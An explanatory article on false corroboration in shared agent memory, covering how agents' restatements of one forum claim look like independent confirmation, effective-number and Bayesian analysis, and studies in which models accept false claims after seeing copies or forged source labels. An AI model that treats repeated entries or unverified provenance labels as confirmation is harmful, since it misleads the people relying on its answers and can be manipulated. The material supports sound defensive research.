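# False corroboration in shared agent memory: telling independent support from one claim repeated

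## How one claim comes to look like several confirmations

False corroboration is agreement that looks independent but comes from a single source. It occurs among AI agents that share a store of notes when one agent writes down a claim, others read it and write it down again, and a later reader takes the repeated notes for separate findings. A single agent can also make this mistake with notes it wrote earlier. In source criticism, the practice of judging where information comes from, historians and journalists call the human form circular reporting. Forged papers about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger gained credibility this way in the early 2000s, as one intelligence agency after another cited them.

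### Agents and the memory they share

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes an agent as a model combined with external tools and other components, which together let it plan, use the tools and interact with an environment. The tools may be a web search, a code interpreter or a company database. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds a goal and a degree of autonomy to the definition. Several agents can also divide a job and work on it together over long periods.

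*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as usually working in separate episodes, in which an agent receives a task, reasons, calls tools, answers and resets, losing whatever it learned. Memory lets an agent keep information between tasks in a store outside the model. The stored text reaches the model only when the agent fetches it into the prompt. A shared memory is a store that several agents write to and read from while they work. An entry is one record in it, usually a claim in a sentence or two.

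Products of this kind are already on sale. Anthropic's launch post for its hosted version, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, describes stores that several agents can use at the same time. According to the product's documentation, *Using agent memory*, each store appears to the agent as a directory of text files, which it reads and writes with its ordinary file tools. In other systems, the agent sends a query and gets back the entries closest to it in meaning.

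Entries vary considerably in what they record besides the claim. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) lists five parts of a write: the agent that made it, the content, who may see it, its place in time, and its provenance, meaning information about where the content came from. The paper uses the term "provenance collapse" for cases where nobody can trace a retrieved entry to its origin. The problem is common enough that *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, describes memory provenance as underdeveloped.

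### The request limit

Suppose five agents, A to E, maintain software that calls an outside service, and they need to know how many requests per minute the service allows.

A searches the web and finds a forum post. Its author thinks the limit is 500 a minute, judging by a test some months back. A stores one sentence: "The service allows 500 requests a minute." The forum post is the root source of this entry, that is, the original observation, document or measurement from which the entry ultimately derives. (The poster's own test lies further back still, but no agent on the team can get at it.)

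A reader of the entry already cannot tell that the claim came from a stranger on a forum, that the stranger hedged it, or when the test took place. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, uses the term "factwashing" for this kind of rewrite, which keeps the claim but loses its standing as hearsay. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) attributes it to designers tuning memory systems for short entries, speed and good retrieval, none of which suffers when a hedge or a date disappears. In a blind-labelled set of memory writes, 55% of those from conversational hearsay lost the claim's standing, compared with 7% of those from business email. A forum post is presumably closer to the hearsay.

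Losing the hedge matters because agents act on how a claim is worded. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave five models the same false claim about a user's access rights in different wordings and counted how often they granted access. Four of the five granted it almost equally often whether a flat statement had no source, was introduced with "a user states" or cited a forged official source. Adding "probably" at least halved the wrongful grants on every model, but "reportedly" had little effect on most of them.

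B, about to start a batch job, searches the store, retrieves A's entry and caps the job at 500 requests a minute. B then writes a note with the same figure. This note is a restatement, which is an entry that repeats an earlier one, word for word or reworded, without new evidence. Storing it is an example of write-back, which means storing any new entry that an agent produced after reading earlier ones. Write-back is not harmful in itself. If B had also checked the provider's documentation, its note would have added new evidence.

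B's note may carry B's name, but it doesn't show what B had read. In Anthropic's product, each change to a file creates a version that identifies the session responsible, but reads are recorded separately, in that session's event stream among all its other tool calls. Even a complete record of reads doesn't show which entries a claim restates. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of six agents over a store that logged every write and retrieval. The log showed which entries an agent had retrieved before it made a claim, but the researchers had to rely on the agents' own incomplete declarations for which of those entries the claim restated.

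A reader also can't tell whether B checked the figure. Suppose the batch job ran without an error but never sent more than 200 requests a minute. That result is as consistent with a limit of 300 as with a limit of 500, so it barely tests the 500 figure. A run close to 500 would have been a real check, but B might have written the same sentence in either case.

C and D do the same as B did. By the time D searches, the store also holds the notes from B and C, so D may well read three entries where B read one. An entry's ancestry is the chain of entries and sources leading back to its root source or sources. The ancestry of D's note has several branches, all ending at the same forum post.

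| Writer | Text in the store | What the writer had read | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The service allows 500 requests a minute. | One forum post | None |
| B | Rate limit is 500 per minute, batch job capped to match. | A's entry | None |
| C | Keep calls under 500 a minute. | A's entry | None |
| D | Limit: 500 req/min. | A's entry, probably B's and C's | None |

A later reader gets the text and perhaps the writers' names, but nothing from the two columns on the right. Even the details that agents do record can be lost when a maintenance step merges similar entries to save room. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a report on memory in deployment, describes a merging step that rebuilt each entry's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the rest, including the entry's support count. A separate bug inflated that count by counting a supporting item twice whenever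 the model listed it twice within one merge.

Then E searches for the limit and gets four entries from four agents, all worded differently and all in agreement. Qi, Xu and Li (2026) point out in *When Not to Write Memory* that five agents repeating a claim may have made five discoveries or may be echoing one stale note. E can't tell which from the wording alone. According to Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Memory Majority*, systems that answer from memory still tend to combine retrieved entries by voting or weighting, as though each were separate evidence. Having a language model weigh the entries doesn't solve the problem, since *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that reprints of a single report made some models more likely to accept a false claim.

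Lin and colleagues call the result a false majority. If a sixth agent had read the provider's documentation and stored a lower figure, E would count four entries against one, although each side has only one root source and the documentation is surely the better one. E might not see the lower figure at all, because similarity search tends to return related entries together and omit the one that differs. If E now stores "limit confirmed by four agents", the next reader finds five entries for that limit, including one that reports a confirmation that never happened.

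### Three routes to the same mistake

In the request-limit story, B, C and D all read A's entry in the store before writing their own, and a record of reads would at least show this. The variety of writers misleads E. Counting writers instead of entries would not help, since there are four of each.

A single agent can also produce many notes that repeat one claim. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that retrieve an old claim, answer from it and write the result back. It defines Memory Echo as the extra exposure in retrieval that an old claim and its descendants gain without independent evidence. In one of its shopping tasks, a user asks for low-carb frozen vegetables after write-back has multiplied an older recommendation of a keto bar. The descendants of that recommendation crowd out the current correction and redirect the choice.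 When the agent only searched and wrote nothing, the store did not change, which suggests that write-back was the cause. Counting writers would reveal the repetition if the log identifies the agent and not merely the session. If it records only sessions, ten sessions of one agent would be counted as ten independent sources.

Agents can also agree because they read the same outside document. Suppose A, B, C and D never search the store and each finds the forum post independently. No entry then descends from another, and a log of reads inside the store would not connect them, because their only common source is outside it. Qi and colleagues also count shared prompts and shared tools as hidden links. For example, four agents that call the same faulty calculator will agree too.

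Because these four agents did some separate work, their notes are decent evidence that the post contains the figure 500, though weaker evidence if all four run on the same model and share its errors. The notes add no evidence about whether the post is right. The amount of evidence in a set of entries therefore depends on the question being asked. Lin and colleagues make this point about retrieval in general, where two entries from one source may complement each other for one query but repeat each other for the next.

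### False claims and overconfident ones

This can happen whether or not the claim is true. The service may never have allowed 500 requests a minute, or it may have allowed them when the poster ran the test and cut the limit since. The limit may also be exactly 500 today. In that last case, E gets the right answer but is more confident than one forum post justifies. E may then skip a check that would have taken a minute, or dismiss a later correction because several entries seem to contradict it. Scoring only E's answers would not reveal this overconfidence until the limit changes.

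Kwon tested a claim that had once been true. In four constructed sessions, a user had administrator rights, then lost them in another session that the agent never saw. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, both kept an unqualified statement of the old rights in all four cases, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the user lost the rights in the same session, both products updated the entry and the agent wrongly granted none. The percentages are rough, with only 16 requests per condition, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The test involved no attacker and no false statement.

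Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, separated a claim's standing from its truth more carefully. They wrote pairs of conversation histories containing the same claim. In one history the user stated it directly, and in the other it came only from a source that could not settle the matter, such as a third party's report. They used 49 combinations of model and memory-writing instructions to turn both histories into memory entries. In 48 of them, at least some secondhand claims ended up looking as authoritative as if the user had made them. The other combination stored no secondhand claims. The average rate was only 17.8% of cases, largely because the systems stored few of these claims. Of those they did store, roughly two in three gained standing they should not have had.

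A false claim needs to be corrected, but a true claim held too confidently only needs to be given its proper weight. A rule that discarded every repeated claim would discard true ones too. For E, the four entries together should carry only as much weight as the one post behind them.

Anyone who builds or judges such a system therefore has to start by working out how much evidence four agreeing entries provide when they share a source. The next steps are to test whether the model that will read the entries counts copies as confirmation, and then to trace the loop through one agent's notes and through a team of agents. The defences follow the order in which an entry is handled: recording its origin when an agent writes it, inferring shared origin where nobody recorded it, deciding which claims to admit, retrieving entries that do not all go back to one source, and combining the retrieved entries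 into a single judgement.

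## Working out what agreeing entries are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how confident E should be after reading four entries that agree. The rule is simplest when written in odds. A claim's odds are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and 0.8 means odds of 4. According to the University of Dundee's explanation, *Bayes' rule*, the odds after seeing evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

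### The request limit in odds

Suppose E starts with even odds that the limit is 500 requests a minute. Suppose also that 70% of reports give that figure if it's right, and 30% do if it's wrong. A single report of 500 then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. It raises E's odds from 1 to 7/3, a probability of 0.70.

If four agents had each learned the figure from a separate source, E could multiply the odds by 7/3 four times, bringing them to 29.6 and the probability to 0.967. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves that a series of checks multiplies the odds this way when their errors are independent given the truth. This independence requires only that one report being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. The reports will still tend to agree, because good reports track the same fact.

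B, C and D copied A, so if A is wrong they are all wrong. Once E has read A's entry, it should expect B's note to give 500 whether or not the limit is 500. B's note therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, as do C's and D's. E's odds stay at 7/3, a probability of 0.70. If E counted the four entries as independent, it would put the chance of error at one in thirty instead of three in ten.

The same mistake can reverse a decision. Suppose the store also holds the sixth agent's entry with the lower figure, and the documentation behind it is right 95% of the time. That entry divides the odds on 500 by 0.95/0.05, or 19. E would then give 500 a probability of 0.61 if it had counted four independent reports, but only 0.11 if it had counted one.

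These figures come from treating the limit as a yes-or-no question. A real limit could take many values, and two unrelated mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong value, so four independent reports of 500 would be stronger evidence than 0.967 implies. The restatements would still add nothing.

### What a report adds to the others

B's note adds nothing because E already has A's entry. If E had found only B's note, it would have been worth as much as A's entry. Any measure of what a report is worth therefore has to account for the reports the reader already has.

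Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, uses such a measure, the conditional mutual information I(Θ; Z | R), where Θ is the fact in question, Z is the new report and R is the reports already in hand. It is the average amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about Θ once R is known. In the request-limit example, E starts with one bit of uncertainty. A first report removes about 0.12 bits on average, a second independent report removes about another 0.10, and a restatement removes none.

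Bara calls a report that adds zero an "epistemic Sybil extension", after the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a computer network poses as many. The definition ignores who wrote the report, how they worded it and whether anyone meant to deceive. It is a theoretical target, since applying it exactly requires the joint probabilities of the fact and all the reports, which nobody running a real memory store has. E also cannot tell from the wording whether a report meets the definition, because Bara proves that identical texts may come from copying or from independent sources.

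The measure does put an upper bound on how much information restatements can carry. Someone who has a source learns nothing more about the limit from restatements of it, so the source and its restatements together carry exactly as much information about the limit as the source alone. The restatements by themselves can't carry more than that. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, which Bara calls "no-minting" in this setting. However many agents summarise, translate or discuss the forum post, their notes can't contain more evidence about the limit than the post does.

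The bound assumes that the agents add no information of their own, but a language model might. B's model may have been trained on the provider's documentation and corrected the figure while paraphrasing A's entry, without noting the change. B's note would then draw on a second source, the training data, which would not appear in a log of the documents B opened.

### Several readings of one document

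The bound limits how much support all the reports from one source can provide together. Reports after the first can still add support, because the first may have captured only part of what the source contains.

The forum post gives one figure that is hard to misread. Suppose instead that an agent has to work out the limit from a long pricing page by combining a base rate, a multiplier for the team's plan and a regional exception. Agents reading the page separately may make different mistakes. Averaging their answers would cancel out some of those mistakes, but it won't help if the page is out of date.

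Bara models this with two kinds of error. The source's figure differs from the truth by a source error with variance (average squared size) σ². Each agent's report differs from the source's figure by a reading error with variance ν². All these errors are independent and follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the bell curve.

Now average m reports of the same source. They all contain the same source error, so averaging leaves it untouched. The reading errors partly cancel, and their variance falls to ν²/m. The average therefore has an error variance of σ² + ν²/m. By comparison, the average of n reports from n separate sources has an error variance of (σ² + ν²)/n. The effective number of reports is the value of n at which the two are equal:

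effective number = (σ² + ν²) / (σ² + ν²/m)

Write ρ for σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of a single report's error variance that comes from the source. It is also the correlation between the errors of any two reports. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by σ² + ν² and rearranging gives:

effective number = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

If the agents copy the source's figure exactly, there is no reading error, so ρ is 1 and any number of reports counts as one independent report. If the source is perfect and all the error comes from reading, ρ is 0 and m reports count as m independent reports. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the effective number of reports rises with m but never exceeds 1/ρ.

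The formula long predates language models. Leslie Kish used it in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* for samples whose members resemble one another. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that dependent sources are together equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived limits on their combined precision.

To estimate ρ, Bara had a small language model work out revenue figures from short memos about invented companies. The source variance was about 2,519 and the reading variance about 5,108, so ρ was 0.33. At that value, the formula gives 32 reports of one memo a worth of about 2.9 independent reports, and adding more reports could never raise this above about 3.

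### Errors that come from a shared model

Even that is too generous if the agents run on the same model, since they may all stumble over the same sentence. Bara therefore adds a correlation γ between the reading errors that different agents make on one document. A part of the reading error, γν², is then common to all the agents, and averaging can't remove it any more than it can remove the source error. The effective-number formula still holds, but with a larger correlation:

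total correlation = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²)

Bara's estimate of γ was 0.719, which makes the total correlation about 0.81 and lowers the ceiling to about 1.2 reports. The table compares the two cases with a third, in which each report comes from a separate document and the errors are unrelated.

| Number of reports | One document, unrelated reading errors | One document, reading errors correlated at 0.719 | A separate document for each report |
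|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 1.16 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.42 | 1.20 | 8 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 1.21 | 16 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 1.22 | 32 |
| No limit | 3.03 | 1.23 | No limit |

With these values, reading two documents once each gives more support than reading one document any number of times. An agent with time for one more search should therefore use it to find a new source. Even if the document were flawless, repeated readings by the same model could never be worth more than about 1.4 reports with γ still at 0.719.

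Running the agents on different models seems to help less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong on Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

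Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture, so better models may well be less independent of one another. These percentages measure how often two agents that are both wrong would store the same wrong answer, which makes an error look like a confirmation. They are not estimates of γ, because the models answered from what they had learned in training and some wrong options are more plausible than others.

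Later tests with more recent models gave similar results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and by the effective-number formula, the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Keeping only the best model from each family didn't help, because the seven that remained were worth 1.93 independent votes.

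Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing families does so little. The chance that two models both accept a false claim depends on how often each of them errs as well as on the correlation between their errors. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation is ρ, the chance is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

In their tests, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that each accept 30% of false claims, this would lower the chance of a shared mistake from 16.6% to 14.5%. Independent errors would give 9%. The benefit they measured was smaller and depended on the method they used to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, shared mistakes fell from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%, and with the other they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

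Asking one model to think harder may make agreement among its answers weaker evidence that they are correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in otherwise identical models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers from the same model were more likely to match with reasoning on. Five identical answers from one model may therefore be the same mistake repeated.

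### Two experiments with agents

Bara also tested what happens when a system ignores all this. Each trial used an invented company, so that the model could not know the answer from training. The company's true quarterly revenue was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance, or the typical distance from the mean) of 100. Each memo was based on a revenue figure that differed from the true one by a random amount, typically about 50. The memo gave one business segment's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first and a third as growth over the previous quarter, and the agent had to work out the total.

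Two rules then combined the agents' reports. The naive rule treated every report as independent, while the source-aware rule used the shared-source formula for unrelated reading errors. Each rule produced an estimate and a 95% interval, which should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain it.

The first experiment used one memo per company, across 300 companies, and raised the number of reports from 1 to 32. Coverage of the naive rule's 95% intervals fell from 0.940 to 0.263, so with 32 reports nearly three in four intervals missed the true value. Bara's figures imply that the standard deviation the rule reported shrank from about 66 to 15, while its typical error grew from about 63 to 84. The error grew because the rule gave the reports increasing weight against the starting assumption that revenue lies near 500, so its estimates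 included more of the memo's error.

The source-aware rule did far better, with coverage between 0.850 and 0.940, but it still drifted below 95% as reports accumulated. The reading errors were not independent. If they had been, the error variance of the averaged reports would have fallen from 7,627 with 1 report to 2,678 with 32, but it fell only from 9,177 to 7,510. When Bara allowed for correlated reading errors, coverage stayed between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara tried this version only after the simpler one failed, and so labels it exploratory. The value of γ came from a separate set of 100 companies, though, so the good fit does not come from tuning on the same data.

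The second experiment held the number of reports at 16 and spread them over 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 separate memos. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 under the naive rule and 0.860 under the source-aware rule. The gap closed steadily as the number of memos rose, and with 16 memos both rules reached 0.927. The naive rule therefore had lower coverage because it treated reports of the same memo as independent, not because there were many reports.

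The result with 16 memos also suggests that the model's errors on different memos were mostly unrelated, even though the same model read each one. That may not hold for the request limit. The model had no prior information about the invented companies, but it may have learned something false about a real service, which could bias its reading of every document on the subject. Kim and colleagues' results make this plausible. Agents that use the same model to read separate documents are therefore more independent than agents that share a document, but they may not be fully independent.

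All the reports in these experiments came from one small model reading one kind of memo, so 0.33 and 0.719 are examples, not constants to build into a system. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors in arithmetic this simple. As reading errors shrink, the source's own error makes up more of the total, so the correlation moves towards 1 and repeated readings are worth even less.

### Where the formula stops being exact

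The formula is exact for measurements whose errors are normally distributed and equally large, with the same correlation between every pair. Bara's data broke the first condition, because about 1.2% of the model's reading errors were more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% in a normal distribution. A real store would break the other two as well, because some entries are made more carefully than others and only some pairs share a source.

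Many entries are yes-or-no claims rather than measurements. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes the same discount for them, which in the simplest case means raising one report's likelihood ratio to the power of the effective number. Wu says this is exact only when the reports are fully independent or pure copies, and is an untested interpolation in between.

Suppose a document is right 75% of the time about whether the limit is 500, and each agent reads it correctly 90% of the time. A single report is then right 70% of the time, as before, counting the rare cases in which an agent misreads a wrong document and so gets the right answer. If four agents separately read the document and agree, E can be almost certain what the document contains. But the probability that the limit is 500 is still only 0.75, because that is how reliable the document is, and further readings can't raise it.

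The correlation between the agents' errors in this example is 0.57. Under the formula, the four reports are worth 1.47 independent ones, which gives a probability of 0.78. With unlimited reports, the probability would reach 0.81. Both probabilities are higher than the document can justify, but 0.78 is much closer to the right answer than the 0.967 that E would get by treating the reports as independent.

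The ceiling of 0.75 is a case of a general result. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) proved that as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the shared evidence is not misleading. For yes-or-no claims from a single source, the source's reliability is a better guide to the limit than 1/ρ.

An average correlation can also hide how often all the models are wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often they all fail together. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A Gaussian model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%, and a more detailed version predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because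 it rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that shared failure is more common than the correlations imply. An effective number calculated from an average correlation may therefore be too high when every entry in the store agrees.

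## Testing whether a model counts copies as confirmation

A model that reads a shared memory should be no more likely to accept a claim after seeing three copies of a report than after seeing one. A tester can check this by showing the model one report and then several copies of it, and comparing how often the model accepts the claim in each case. In the request-limit example, E's model would see A's entry alone and then all four entries, and would say each time whether the service allows 500 requests a minute.

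The tester can then vary the copies' wording, their apparent outlets or agents, and what the tester tells the model about their origin, changing one at a time. If the tester says nothing about origin, the model can reasonably become slightly more likely to accept the claim, because reports from three outlets might be independent. Once the model learns that the reports share one source, it should find them only as persuasive as a single report.

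### Three copies of a false claim

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* tested four models as fact-checkers. The researchers ran two small ones themselves, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion). The other two were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read short reports from made-up news outlets and answered True or False, with little room to reason first.

The main test used 80 false claims about invented people, such as where someone was born. Models can't have learned about these people in training, so any change in their answers must come from the prompt. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. When the researchers used false claims about well-known facts instead, the models' own knowledge limited acceptance. Three copies raised it from 7% to 24% for phi4 and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results for invented people are the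 better guide to the many facts in shared memories that no model could have learned in training, such as a team's access rules or a customer's settings.

The table shows the share of the 80 false claims that each model accepted in the other eight conditions. Except where noted, the copies were identical and each came from a different outlet.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
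|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Five copies | 55% | 78% | 100% | 86% |
| Ten copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies among seven unrelated reports | 40% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies and a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten copies and the same note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |

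The two small models treated copies as confirmation. When given three copies of a report instead of one, Llama 3.2 switched from rejecting to accepting on 52 of the 80 claims and phi4 on 55, and neither switched from accepting to rejecting on any. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, so copies could raise its acceptance rate only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but this could be chance, since it switched to accepting on 22 claims and to rejecting on 12.

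Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. The longer prompt may explain the drop for Llama 3.2, but not for phi4. Adding unrelated reports to the three copies also lowered Llama 3.2's acceptance. Some of phi4's ten-copy answers were cut off by the length limit before giving a verdict, but even excluding those, it accepted only 61% of claims. A tester who compared only one copy and ten copies would have underestimated how easily repetition sways both models.

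All four models had only the reports as evidence, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. Copies therefore made the small models more likely to accept a claim, whether it was true or false.

### What an Unsure option changes

A single unconfirmed report about a stranger is a poor basis for answering either True or False, but a model with only those two options has to choose one. The researchers therefore repeated five of the conditions with a third option, Unsure. phi4 then accepted 33% of the false claims after one report and 96% after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% after one report and 59% after three copies, and its remaining answers were all Unsure. Without the Unsure option, Gemini had already accepted 64% after one report, which hid most of its response to copies.

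The forced choice also distorted the effect of the note, which described the copies as reprints of one wire story. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer only True or False, it accepted no claims that came with the note, far below its rate for a single report. It accepted no true claims about invented people either. When it could also answer Unsure, it did so for every claim, close to its 89% for a single report. So the note led it to treat three copies much like one report, as it should, but the forced choice made it reject claims it was unsure about. A memory system that only lets a model admit or reject an entry could therefore lose true claims when it adds such notes.

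### Wording, outlets and notes about origin

The researchers ran follow-up tests to find which features of the reports had influenced the models. The tests used the same 80 false claims, with three reports each, and allowed only True or False as answers.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, all from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
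| Three copies and a false note that they are independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| Three copies and a table of their original source | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three wordings and a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |
| Three copies from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 100% | 50% |
| Three wordings from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 34% | 95% | 100% | 97% |

Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets. It accepted 71% of the claims when three outlets carried the copies and none when a single outlet carried all three. phi4 responded both to the number of outlets and to repetition from a single outlet. In a shared memory, the writers' names correspond to the outlets, so four restatements of one claim under four agents' names could mislead either model.

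Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the three reports used different words, compared with 76% when they were identical. Reporters who work separately rarely write the same sentence, but these versions only reworded the claim and added no detail that a separate investigation might have turned up, so the result doesn't show that the model can recognise independent reporting. Agents produce the same kind of restatement, as when B, C and D reworded A's entry about the request limit without checking it. A model that takes varied wording for independence would mistake such entries for confirmation. Even with a note that the versions were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 36% of the claims, and phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly all of them.

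Notes about origin had little effect on the two small models. The one-source note changed Llama 3.2's acceptance from 71% to 74% and phi4's from 90% to 82%, and neither change was statistically significant. A plain table listing each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction, worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it, too, had little effect on phi4. Builders who plan to rely on labels should therefore test more than one format on the model they will use.

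A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance for any model, but this may not hold for every kind of label. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing confirms the claim. Anyone who can write the label can therefore give evidence more weight by attributing it to a trusted source.

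Correct information about sources can also lead models to underweight distinct documents. *Copies or Sources?* (2026) compared models' answers with exact Bayesian probabilities. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports that statements about sources in that study reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which would lower the final odds by about 4% to 11%. This reduction is small compared with the swings that copies caused in the small models.

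### Repetition against a better source

E's problem is worst when several restatements of a weak source contradict one entry from a good source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested a similar conflict on 13 models with downloadable weights. Each model saw two tables about the same fictional person, place or organisation. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as the location of a headquarters, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured how much the model's probability for each answer changed when they named the sources.

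With one table on each side, most of the models preferred a government agency or a newspaper to a private individual or a social media account. The researchers then gave the social media side more support in three different ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift from the original preference | Version the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 34 points | Social media |
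| Two accounts, both named above a single table | 6 points | Government |
| One account, with the same table twice | 30 points | Social media |

Naming two accounts above a single table barely moved the models, while showing the table twice under one account moved them almost as far as showing it once under each of two accounts. Most of the effect came from repeating the text rather than from adding supporters. Repeating information with no named source also overturned most models' preference for information that had one. A memory store that keeps unsourced restatements of a claim next to a properly sourced correction may therefore lead models to favor the claim.

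Both studies tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, with opposite results. Three copies from one outlet had no effect on the model in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, but two copies from one account reversed its preference in the other study. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* used a compressed version of the model and had it accept or reject a single claim. The other study had it choose between conflicting tables and measured the probabilities behind its answer. Any of these differences could matter, so a builder should run the test in the format the real system uses.

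Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added: "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original preferences. They got better results by fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with and without repeated tables, and combining this with a prompt about credibility. When the model chose between a government source and no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

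*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested four models on 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, using real web documents. The models saw documents that opposed their initial answer, either distinct ones or paraphrases of a single one. Distinct documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and paraphrases did so in 70% to 77%. But when an answer changed, it took more paraphrases (about 1.7 to 2.2 on average) than distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5), so it is unclear whether paraphrases are more persuasive than distinct documents. Because the average for paraphrases is well above one, some answers must have changed only after a second or later paraphrase, which added no evidence.

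Asking a model what influenced its answer can't replace such comparisons. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had influenced its answer most, then checked by removing the documents one at a time. The model named the right one on only 26% of 200 questions.

### Recognising a shared origin and using it

A model may miss that two reports share an origin, or it may recognise this and still count them separately. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) uses medical papers to separate these two failures. One clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report followed by analyses of subgroups or side effects. The later papers can add useful detail, but they are still based on the same trial.

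In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the model already had the main paper from the STRIVE trial. In a recognition test, the model then saw two more papers, one from STRIVE and one from a separate trial, ARISE, and had to say which was independent. In a separate call, it saw only one new paper and had to judge the combined evidence, including whether the new paper independently supported the claim.

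When asked to pick out the independent trial, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in all ten calls for each of three medical topics. But when it judged the combined evidence, it marked the second of two papers from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five calls for each topic. It did not make this mistake with exact repeats of a paper. A test that used only identical copies would therefore have missed the error.

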